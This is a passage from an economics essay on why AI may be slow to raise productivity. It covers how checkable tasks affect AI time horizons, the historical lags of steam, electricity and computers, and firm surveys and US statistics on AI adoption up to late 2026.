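The Redwood researcher attributes the long horizons to how easy the tasks are to check. AI companies can train models on tasks that a computer can score, and the AI can also test its own work as it goes and correct mistakes before they accumulate. The researcher thinks the second advantage is larger. They expect a wide gap between tasks that AI can check for itself and tasks that only its trainers can check, and a much narrower gap between tasks that only trainers can check and tasks that are hard for anybody to check.

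| Kind of work | 50% time horizon compared with METR's suite |
|---|---|
| Large software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas | About 20 times as long |
| Tasks chosen at random inside AI companies | A half to a third as long |
| Computer tasks that depend on reading a screen | A fortieth to a hundredth as long |

The first two rows are the Redwood researcher's estimates, and the last is METR's. METR attributes the last gap partly to AI's weak visual abilities, so a short horizon does not always mean that context is missing.

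When a firm uses AI, checking the output is often the scarce input. Suppose a job takes an employee 10 hours. The firm has AI try it first, somebody checks the result, and the employee does the job from scratch if the AI has failed. If the AI succeeds half the time and checking takes 6 hours, the job takes 11 hours on average, which is longer than without AI. Raising the success rate to 90% cuts the average to 7 hours. Keeping the success rate at 50% but cutting the check to 6 minutes brings the average down to 5.1 hours.

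In this case a firm gains more from a cheap and reliable check than from a much better AI. Such a check is itself organisational capital. To build one, an insurer has to agree on what a correct settlement is, collect past claims on which its experts agree, and keep the collection up to date as laws and prices change. Some results are also slow to appear, since the insurer may not learn for two years whether a customer will go to court.

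### Mathematics as the opposite case

Mathematics needs very little of this preparation. An open problem comes with exact definitions, and the background knowledge is in published books and papers. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, can show whether an answer is right.

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and, in October 2026, posted 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that a result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000.

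One of the papers is 199 pages long and proves a major result about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are spaced. It probably cost far more than the average paper, because OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for it. But the formal statement that Lean verified is nine lines long, so a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true can read those lines and rely on Lean to check the proof. A manager reviewing an AI's plan to reorganise a claims department has no comparable way to check it.

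The model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems, all of which mathematicians had failed to solve. That rate is useful when a computer can detect the failures. An insurer whose staff had to read a hundred settlements to find nine good ones would do better without the AI. Even in mathematics, only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and people have to read the rest. OpenAI withdrew three of its proofs within days and had to repair 14 others.

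The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that we can infer much about AI in general from the results. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he allows that the system might be a step towards general intelligence, but suspects it may only be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers are easy to check. The software results show that the ability extends beyond mathematics, though mainly to other work that a computer can check. The judgement tasks in METR's November update fit Marcus's suspicion better.

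Even a correct proof affects the economy only after people work with it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but had no doubt that some uses would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas, or once somebody left that work to AI as well.

### Data as a produced asset

Outside mathematics, much of the information that AI needs is private, and firms have to produce it. National accountants have begun to recognise this. According to the UN Statistics Division, countries agreed in 2024 to treat data as a produced asset in the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for calculating GDP. The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), a resolution, recommends the new rules to all member states. Only a handful of the changes affect GDP, and the UN Statistics Division lists data among the few that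 may affect it noticeably. Statistics Canada has worked on estimates of data assets since 2019, according to ISI's *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025).

Singh (2025) sets out the main rules for counting data as capital. Data has to meet the usual test of lasting more than a year, but statisticians can rarely tell how long a firm will use the data it makes for itself, so they count all of it. They value it by adding up the costs of producing it, starting with planning how to collect it.

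One practical reason to value data at cost is that firms seldom sell their claim files or maintenance records, so there is no market price. Statisticians already value other assets that firms make for their own use this way. But the cost of data is a poor guide to its value. Suppose two insurers each spend $1 million cleaning up old claim files, so the accounts record the same value for both. One set is accurate and lets an AI system settle small claims, saving $3 million a year, while the other is full of errors and saves nothing.

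Valuing data at cost also misses changes in value caused by new technology. If a new model can read handwritten notes that an insurer scanned ten years ago, the scans become far more valuable although nobody has spent anything more on them. AI is likely to cause many such jumps, so this method corrects only part of the J-curve problem. Statisticians would count the clean-up as output in the year it happens, but when the files turn out to be worth more than they cost, the extra return would still look like a rise in total factor productivity.

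The new rules also leave out non-digital data. If an experienced adjuster remembers which garages inflate their repair bills, that knowledge is missing from the accounts, and an AI cannot use it until somebody records it. Recording it takes up the time of the employees who know most, and the accounts will count that time as investment only if statisticians can identify it.

### Whether AI can find the context itself

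Optimists reply that AI will soon collect the missing information with little help. Agents can search a firm's files, use its software and read far more text at once than earlier models could. They already do something similar in MirrorCode, where nobody explains how the original program works and they have to run it to find out. Import AI (2026) stresses that they must also work out a structure for the whole program themselves. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% on the benchmark.

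Whether this works inside a firm depends on where the information is. Bontadini and colleagues include two kinds of asset in organisational capital. The first is written procedures, software settings and decision rules, which an agent can read once the firm gives it access. The second is trust between business partners and a shared understanding among managers. An agent could learn some of this from old emails, but it would have to ask people for the rest, and they would have to be willing to answer.

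Studies of software developers provide some evidence that the gap is shrinking. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that AI slowed down experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models seem to have made such developers noticeably faster. The true gain was probably larger than measured, because some developers refused to take part, or left out certain tasks, when they expected AI to speed up the work. Programmers are a favourable case, though, because their work is already digital and comes with tests.

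The Redwood researcher found that AI's poor judgement was the biggest obstacle to automating small research projects, and thinks its judgement is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

The effect on forecasts depends on whether the gap between benchmarks and real work stays constant or grows. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and horizons on real tasks are always a half to a third as long as on benchmarks, real work lags by only four to six months. Naam (2026) calculated much larger gaps at an 80% success rate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would still delay real work by only about a year and a half.

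A growing gap would be far more serious. If horizons on real tasks doubled every seven months while benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the gap would triple each year, and a forecast that extended the benchmark trend would become less accurate every year. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. In March the Redwood researcher had seen no rapid growth in the gap at AI companies. Naam's evidence is more recent, but it covers only a few months and compares measured horizons with inferred ones, so it is too early to treat the slower growth as a trend.

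## How long earlier general purpose technologies took to raise productivity

Evidence on AI in real work covers only a few years, too short a time to show how long firms will take to adapt. Economists who expect a long wait argue from history instead, mainly from steam, electricity and computers. Each took decades to raise national productivity noticeably, though not always because firms were slow to reorganise.

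A technology may be slow to raise productivity because it is at first too expensive or crude for most uses, because firms' existing buildings and machines still work and aren't yet worth replacing, or because people still have to work out how to organise production around it. Only the last of these creates organisational capital. Compute-based forecasts already allow for improvements in the technology itself.

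### Steam

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimated how much stationary engines, railways and steamships together added to growth in British output per worker.

| Period | Growth added by steam, in percentage points a year | Total gain over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 0.6% |
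| 1830–1850 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 | 9% |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 | 13% |

The estimates combine the increase in steam power per worker with the savings as that power became cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower from a stationary engine fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Britain had about 9.7 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the saving was about £38 million a year, or 1.8% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

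Steam was slow to raise productivity mainly because early engines were expensive to run. In a cotton mill near Manchester, steam power cost about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830, £13 in 1850 and £8 in 1870. Watt's low-pressure engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5. Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive, adopted high-pressure engines decades before cotton mills, which found them uneconomic until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Water power remained so competitive that steam did not catch up with it until 1830.

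Reorganisation had little to do with steam's delay in raising productivity. According to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), manufacturers switched from water to steam with little change to how they designed factories or arranged machines. Crafts's figures omit some wider benefits of steam, such as the larger factories that a more efficient engine made possible from the 1860s, and those may have required new methods. But the early decades of steam are weak evidence that organisational capital delays a technology's effect on productivity.

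Earlier general purpose technologies are also a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. The price of steam power fell by a factor of five between 1830 and 1910. If computation per dollar doubles every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, the price of computation falls by the same factor in about six years.

### Electricity

American factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Until then, one steam engine or water wheel had usually powered a whole factory. It turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even when only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required.

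Devine describes three stages in the change to electricity. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s, some began to give each group of machines a shorter shaft with its own motor, an arrangement known as group drive. Under unit drive, which became the norm only after the First World War, every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared.

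| Year | Electric motors' share of the power that drove factory machines | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of the power used in US manufacturing, but output per hour had grown more slowly over the previous ten years than in any of the three decades before that. Output per hour then grew by 72% over the next decade.

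Replacing the engine alone could not have achieved this, because driving the machines accounted for less than a tenth of production costs. Cutting that bill by a fifth would have lowered total costs by less than 2%. The larger gains came from using the factory differently. With unit drive, a manager could place machines in the order the work moved, install cranes where the shafts had been, and keep the rest of the room running when one motor failed. At the US Government Printing Office, individual motors cut the electricity used per impression by 12% when all 13 presses in a group were running. They also increased the pressroom's output by 15%, which was worth far more than the electricity saved.

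The price of electricity explains part of the delay. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that electrification gained momentum only after 1914–1917, when large power stations and regional networks made electricity much cheaper in real terms. In 1909, factories generated their own power for 64% of their electric motor capacity. By 1919, they bought power from utilities for 57% of it.

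David and Wright attribute more of the delay to existing factories. Buildings full of shafts and belts still worked, and scrapping them early would have lost money. Group drive appealed to owners because they could add it to their existing equipment. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms built new factories suited to electricity, often with a single floor and lighter walls, since the buildings no longer had to hold up heavy shafts.

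In 1891 H. C. Spaulding described a printing house in which every press would have its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive, and the Government Printing Office was running presses that way by 1899. But engineers went on debating whether unit drive was worth the cost, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive, in which one motor runs several machines, for some purposes. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range.

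Pioneers had shown how to make the change about 25 years before most factories did. Each factory still had to plan its own layout and train its staff to work in it, which are investments in organisational capital. Nobody can say how much of the delay this work caused, because firms usually rebuilt and reorganised at the same time.

Electricity was only one cause of the surge in manufacturing productivity. Annual growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity rose from less than 1% over about three decades to more than 5% between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and real industrial wages were 50–70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. David and Wright think the surge happened because these changes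 in the labour market coincided with electrification.

Other countries caught up faster. Britain created a national electricity board in 1926 and built most of its grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British manufacturers used electricity about as widely as American ones. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War. By 1930 Japan had gone further than the United States in electrifying its factories, although it depended entirely on borrowed technology. Many small Japanese workshops mechanised for the first time with electric motors, so they had no shafts to replace.

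David and Wright explain that a country that adopts a technology once it is mature can avoid repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Firms that adopt AI later may benefit in the same way if consultants, software suppliers and departing employees carry working methods from one firm to another. Methods that depend on one firm's files and customers would spread less easily.

### Computers

Intel introduced the first microprocessor in 1971. About 25 years later, growth in American labour productivity rose from 1.5% to 2.4% a year. The table breaks that growth down by source, using estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that Crafts reports. Its figures for computing equipment include software and telecommunications equipment.

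| Source of growth, in percentage points a year | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing equipment per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| More efficient production of computing equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| More of other kinds of capital per worker | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| More efficient production in the rest of the economy | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Total | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

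Computers added 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 1990, more than steam ever had. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), Crafts had likewise found that computers' contribution was relatively large before 1995. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle may be why people expected so much of them so soon.

The price of computing had been falling for decades, but computers were still a small part of business equipment in the late 1980s. Firms rarely had to scrap anything to adopt them. Many added personal computers to their mainframes and used the PCs largely as terminals.

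According to David and Wright, new methods developed slowly partly because of the direction the technology took. In the 1980s, general-purpose personal computers displaced single-task machines such as word processors. Firms then chose the uses that needed the least reorganisation. Employees produced better-looking documents and more reports, but the structure of their work hardly changed. David and Wright compare this to group drive, in which factories added motors but kept much of the old system.

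Whether reorganisation caused the acceleration of the 1990s is less clear. Productivity growth rose by 0.89 points between the last two periods in the table. Extra computing equipment accounts for 0.56 points of that rise, and more efficient production of the equipment for 0.36. The gains of firms that reorganised should appear in the last line above the total, but that line fell by 0.14 points. The J-curve could explain the fall, because firms were making a lot of uncounted investment at the time. The better evidence comes from individual firms, whose gains from computers kept growing for five to seven years in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's data.

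### How long technologies take to reach other countries

Three cases in two countries are a small sample, but economists have built larger ones by estimating when each country began to use a technology. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital and clean-energy ones, in 139 countries. It found an average lag of 41 years.

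Both studies found shorter lags for newer technologies. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, also found that differences between countries in how much they use a technology have narrowed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

The 45-year average should not be used as a forecast for AI in a rich country, because it includes poor countries and measures only the time until a technology arrives. The history of electricity shows that productivity may not rise until decades later.

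The arrival of a technology is also a poor guide to how much people will use it. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* compares telephone calls relative to the size of the economy in six countries, including the United States, Japan and Malawi. The lines on its graph look roughly like one curve shifted sideways and up or down. The sideways distance shows how late the telephone arrived, and the vertical distance shows how heavily people used it afterwards. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) applies this idea to 25 technologies and attributes the vertical differences to obstacles such as barriers to adoption. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization's paper, developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

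Suppose a technology reaches one country a year later than another, and firms in the later country use it half as much. After 20 years the one-year delay hardly matters, but the later country still gets only about half the benefit. AI already arrives with almost no delay wherever people have internet access, so the fact that arrival lags have shortened over time doesn't show that firms will use AI deeply any sooner.

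There is some evidence that countries have also caught up faster in how intensively they use newer technologies. In 1990 Uruguay used electricity about as intensively as the United States had in 1949, a gap of 41 years. In 2002 Spain had roughly as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, a gap of 13 years.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the best-known case that AI will follow the pattern of earlier general purpose technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they draw on past technological revolutions, in which adoption was slow and uncertain, and expect AI's transformative effects to be slow too, "on the timescale of decades". By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will shape what AI does to society, and that AI will not determine its own future. They would also call electricity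 normal, so the word does not mean unimportant.

Narayanan described the mechanism in four stages in slides for a World Bank conference. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people try the products, and organisations eventually change their structure and business models to suit the products. Each stage needs its own measure. Benchmarks track the inventions, surveys track early adoption, and only economic statistics show whether organisations have adapted. Narayanan notes, for example, that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The same distinction between first use and depth of use appears in the cross-country studies.

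Narayanan also argues that slow adoption holds back the technology itself, because developers have already used most of what AI can learn from the internet and it now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If this is right, compute-based forecasts of capability are too early, as are forecasts of economic growth. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* calls this a central question and asks whether developers can build human-level AI in isolation from the real world. Narayanan's argument is weaker for software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, than for work such as settling insurance claims.

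A common objection is that AI travels over networks that already exist, so an insurer can rent it by the month without new buildings or wiring. According to daily.dev's *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can get access to a tool instantly and still need a long time to integrate it into their work. Existing networks remove most of the delay that came from waiting for power stations and replacing usable factories, but firms still have to redesign jobs. Physical replacement would also matter again if AI took over manual work, because firms would have to buy robots and perhaps rebuild around them.

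Other critics reject the comparison itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* argues that even the industrial revolution is too small a comparison. When machines replaced muscle, people could turn to mental work, and it is unclear what they would turn to if machines did that too. This argument is more about the size of the effect than its timing, but size can affect timing because a firm that expects to halve its costs has more reason to reorganise quickly than one that expects to save 2%.

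### Where to start the clock

Much of the disagreement about lags comes from the choice of starting date. The first column of figures below counts from an early practical version of each technology, and the second counts from when the technology became cheap or useful enough for many ordinary firms. Both count to when productivity growth sped up.

| Technology | Years from an early practical version | Years from wide usefulness |
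|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | About 80 (from Watt's patent in 1769) | About 10 (from better boilers in the early 1840s) |
| Electricity in the United States | About 40 (from the first commercial power stations in 1882) | About 5 (from the fall in power prices in 1914–1917) |
| Computers in the United States | About 25 (from the microprocessor in 1971) | About 10 (from the spread of personal computers in the mid-1980s) |

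The longer lags include the time that engineers spent improving the technology. A forecast of usable capability already includes that time, so adding 40 years to it would count the time twice. The shorter lags are the better comparison, but growth had only begun to speed up by the end of them, and most of the gains arrived over the following decade or later. The three cases together support a lag of roughly 5 to 20 years between when ordinary firms can use a technology profitably and when a country has much of the benefit. If ordinary firms can first use AI profitably in 2030, the economic effects would become large between 2035 and 2050.

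This range is less certain than it looks. The dates in the last column are judgements made in hindsight, and people can easily conclude that a technology became good enough just before firms adopted it. For AI, people disagree even about which system was the early practical version. It could be the image-recognition systems of 2012 or ChatGPT, released in 2022. The sample also includes only technologies that succeeded, so it doesn't show how often a promising technology fails to raise productivity.

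Adding more historical cases might not help much. Economists have classed technologies from the waterwheel to lasers as general purpose, and David and Wright doubt that history contains so many separate revolutions. They also found that computers spread in American business at almost the same rate as one kind of electric motor had in 1899–1914, but they warned against using the resemblance to predict the future of computers, because how quickly a technology spreads depends on future private decisions and public policy.

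## What firm surveys and national statistics show about AI so far

Economists can now check the historical parallels against data on AI itself. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the American evidence as of mid-2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that firms were adopting AI quickly, but most still used it lightly or not at all, and it had added little to national productivity so far. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they attribute most of the rise to causes that predate generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

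So far AI has affected the economy mainly through the spending to build it. Investment in data centres has climbed sharply, and prices of memory chips and software have risen enough to push up overall inflation. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) estimate in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that AI-related spending added meaningfully to GDP growth from 2025 to early 2026, though in some quarters imported equipment offset much of the gain. This growth comes from building and equipping data centres, so it would appear even if AI did not make the firms using it more productive.

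### How many firms use AI, and how much

Estimates of the share of firms that use AI differ more than tenfold between studies. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. That figure comes from the Census Bureau, which asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Surveys that ask executives about a list of technologies, including robots and image processing, give much higher figures.

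The largest of these is Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), *Firm Data on AI*. With help from three central banks and an Australian university, they surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors, but these respondents were unpaid, and staff had checked the identities of those in the American and British surveys by telephone.

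| Country | Firms using AI | Firms reporting no effect on productivity in the past three years | Average productivity gain expected over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| Britain | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | 1.4% |

An earlier version of the paper by Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026) reported that over 80% of firms had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity, and that figure is still cited. The revised figures are 89% for productivity and more than 90% for employment.

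Light use explains much of these answers. The executives themselves used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28% did not use it at all. American employees reported about 1.8 hours in a separate survey. If someone works 40 hours a week, spends 1.8 of them with AI and gets 20% more done in that time, their weekly output rises by 0.9%. Even this gain assumes that people use the time they save for more work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates assume this without evidence.

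Yotzov and colleagues estimate that AI raised productivity by 0.29% over three years. The figure is rough, because executives chose from five answers such as "more than 5%", and the researchers counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%. If two firms in a hundred had doubled their productivity, the estimated average would be nearly two percentage points too low. Executives also had to guess what their sales per employee would have been without AI.

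There is still good reason to take these forecasts seriously, because the same panels' predictions of their own sales and staffing a year ahead closely match the results. The productivity gain they expect, 1.4% over three years, is a little under half a percentage point a year. That is far above Acemoglu's forecast and far below anything in GATE, although 60% of firms expect no effect on productivity. Between early 2025 and the following winter, the three-year gain that British executives expected rose from 1.5% to 1.9%, and the share of British firms using AI rose from 61% to 71%.

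Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American corporate executives and found large differences between firms. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that adoption is widespread but shallow, and that executives perceive larger gains than appear in their firms' measured productivity. The gains seem to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. An insurer that uses AI to answer customers' questions better may not gain customers until a year later, so a manager could notice the improvement well before sales per employee rise. Managers may also overestimate how much a tool they chose has helped.

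### A dip in American factories

The surveys of executives rely on opinion. The best evidence from production records comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), a study of manufacturing by McElheran, Yang and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson. They worked with the Census Bureau to add questions on AI to a compulsory survey of factories. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used AI in 2021, mostly technology such as cameras that spot defects or software that predicts when a machine will fail.

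The researchers combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use, then estimated how productivity differed between plants one standard deviation apart on the index, a typical distance between an average plant and a heavier user. They made the comparison in three ways and repeated the third with only older plants.

| Comparison | Estimated loss from using more AI |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021 that were alike in size, equipment, management and other recorded ways | 1.3% |
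| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% |
| Plants in 2021 whose AI use depended on having people who understood AI | About 44% |
| The same method, only plants at least 25 years old | About 68% |

The two larger figures adjust for the possibility that better plants are more likely to adopt AI, which would hide any harm from it. The researchers compared plants by whether the manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers did not name it used more AI and were less productive. If AI expertise affects productivity only through AI use, dividing the productivity gap between the two groups by the gap in AI use gives the effect of AI.

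The gap in AI use was only about 8%, though, so the method multiplies a small productivity difference, and any error in it, by about twelve. McElheran and colleagues attribute the 44% only to a narrow group of plants, about 3% of the sample, that were on the edge of adopting AI and often had few digital records. The Census Bureau's first version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* called the results causal evidence, but the December 2025 draft says definitive causal estimates are not the aim. The two smaller estimates are a safer guide, and all the estimates have the same sign.

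The recovery is less certain than the dip. Firms that used AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years in employment, sales and output per worker. More AI use was associated with 0.8% more employment, while manufacturing employment as a whole fell by 1.5%. But the comparison includes only firms that survived. If 100 firms of equal size adopt AI, ten close and the other 90 each increase output by 5%, the survivors have grown but the group's total output has fallen by 5.5%. The researchers also don't know in which year each firm began using AI, so they cannot say how long the dip lasts.

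McElheran and colleagues argue that the losses are real and do not come only from uncounted investment. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants also abandoned management practices that had worked, such as having shop-floor employees review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. Using other researchers' estimates of what such practices are worth, they calculate that abandoning them accounts for about half of the older plants' loss.

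These plants lost organisational capital that they already had. The productivity J-curve of Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumes that firms give up output to build hidden assets. If an insurer's adjusters stop meeting to compare difficult claims because an AI system now sorts them, the insurer may instead lose knowledge that it had built up over years. Young firms had less of this capital to lose, and once the researchers allowed for age, AI's effect on the productivity of the youngest firms was positive.

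The study's data end before generative AI arrived. A chatbot doesn't require a new production line, so the dips may be smaller in office work. But AI can also disrupt office routines, and nobody has yet studied that with data this detailed.

### Who earns the income from digital capital

Bontadini and colleagues look for the spread of AI in the income that businesses earn from computers, software and software research. If AI were transforming insurance, for example, a growing share of the industry's income should be a return on this digital capital, and a smaller share should go to wages or other equipment. Their US data cover 1987 to 2024.

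In American business, the share of income from software and software research has risen sharply since 2017. Most of the rise comes from the industries that produce software, which make up about 6% of the economy outside farming. An earlier paper by the same economists attributes more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity to these industries. In the rest of the economy, the share of digital capital rose only modestly, and part of that rise came from manufacturers and research companies doing more of their own software research.

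Part of this concentration comes from how statisticians treat cloud services. In an invented example, an insurer has revenue of $100 million and buys $40 million of goods and services, including $2 million of AI through the cloud. The accounts credit it with $60 million of income. If it owned the same system, they would show purchases of $38 million and income of $62 million, with the extra $2 million as a return on digital capital. The actual rules count that $2 million as the cloud company's revenue, which leaves national income unchanged but makes the software industry look more important and hides the insurer's use of AI.

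Bontadini and colleagues corrected for this by adding each industry's cloud payments to its digital capital income, which appreciably narrowed the gap between software producers and other industries. The correction is rough because they could not separate AI from ordinary cloud storage and computing. It also leaves out anything that users did not pay the cloud companies for, including reorganising their own businesses.

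Like other hidden capital, uncounted cloud capital distorts measured productivity in two opposite ways, because missing output lowers it and missing input raises it. Bontadini and colleagues expect the effect of missing output to be larger while cloud use is rising fast, so official figures probably understate the productivity of industries that use AI. Renting AI would then cause a dip in measured productivity even at a firm that changed none of its processes.

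Income shares are also a slow signal, because they depend on price as well as quantity. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price of a constant amount of AI capability fell by about 38.5% a year between March 2023 and March 2026, though with only 19 usable model releases, the data are compatible with anything from 14% to 56%. At the central estimate, a firm that spends the same amount every year gets about 63% more AI each year. A flat share of income could therefore hide a rapid increase in use.

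They also estimated how firms in nine industries and 12 countries, mostly European, responded when the prices of digital capital and other inputs changed. Every elasticity of substitution was below one, so when an input gets cheaper, its share of spending falls. If the same holds for AI, even a small rise in its share of spending outside the software industry would be a sign that its use is spreading.

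Their simulations, which extend these estimates, show labour's share of income rising as digital capital gets cheaper. In America, it has fallen instead. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Other forces may explain the fall, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on elasticities from data that end in 2019.

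### Whether the upturn has begun

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that the AI productivity take-off was "finally visible". As Ma recounts, the government had just cut its estimate of 2025 American job growth from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, and concluded that firms were moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that Brynjolfsson also co-founded an AI consulting firm.

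Imas, who had written that the gains found in individual studies were not yet visible in national figures, also changed that view in March after a large upward revision to the data. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American business rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, and was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

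Quarterly figures are volatile, however, and subject to revision. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* had put growth over the same year at 2.1%. Within weeks, statisticians revised that figure by 0.3 percentage points, as much as the whole effect that executives attributed to AI over three years.

The timing is a bigger problem for Brynjolfsson's reading, because the faster growth since 2019 began three years before ChatGPT. Carollo and colleagues therefore look for older causes. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, takes a middle position. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?"), reports Furman's estimate that AI has added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. The latest official figures imply that productivity is about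 5% higher than it would have been at the earlier pace, so AI would account for about a tenth of the difference.

The article also quotes Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD, who calculated that total factor productivity did not drive growth in 2024 and 2025 and was falling in 2026. If so, workers were producing more because they had more equipment, not because firms were using it better. Mihov spoke in July, before the strong third quarter.

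The executive survey is also hard to reconcile with a large productivity gain from AI in 2025. By Brynjolfsson's figures, productivity growth that year was 1.3 percentage points above its average. Executives in the United States, Britain and Germany reported productivity gains from AI of 0.24–0.29% over three years. Even if all of that gain had come in 2025, it would explain only about a fifth of the extra growth, unless a few firms had very large gains or the gains went to AI companies.

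Soto and colleagues compared productivity growth across industries grouped by how much of their work AI could affect, with information, finance and professional services at the top and construction, transport, hotels and utilities at the bottom. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, but it had done so for years, and the trend in each of the three groups has stayed about the same. Manufacturing output per hour was slightly lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. That would fit a dip like the one McElheran and colleagues found, but manufacturing productivity had already barely grown between 2007 and 2019.

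Growing AI use also casts doubt on the idea of a harvest. In the earlier worked example, measured productivity overshot mainly because firms cut back their hidden investment. In 2025 and 2026, firms were still starting to use AI, and those already using it were using it more. Some early adopters may have finished reorganising, but it would be surprising if the whole economy had.

### Hidden investment, real delay or weak technology

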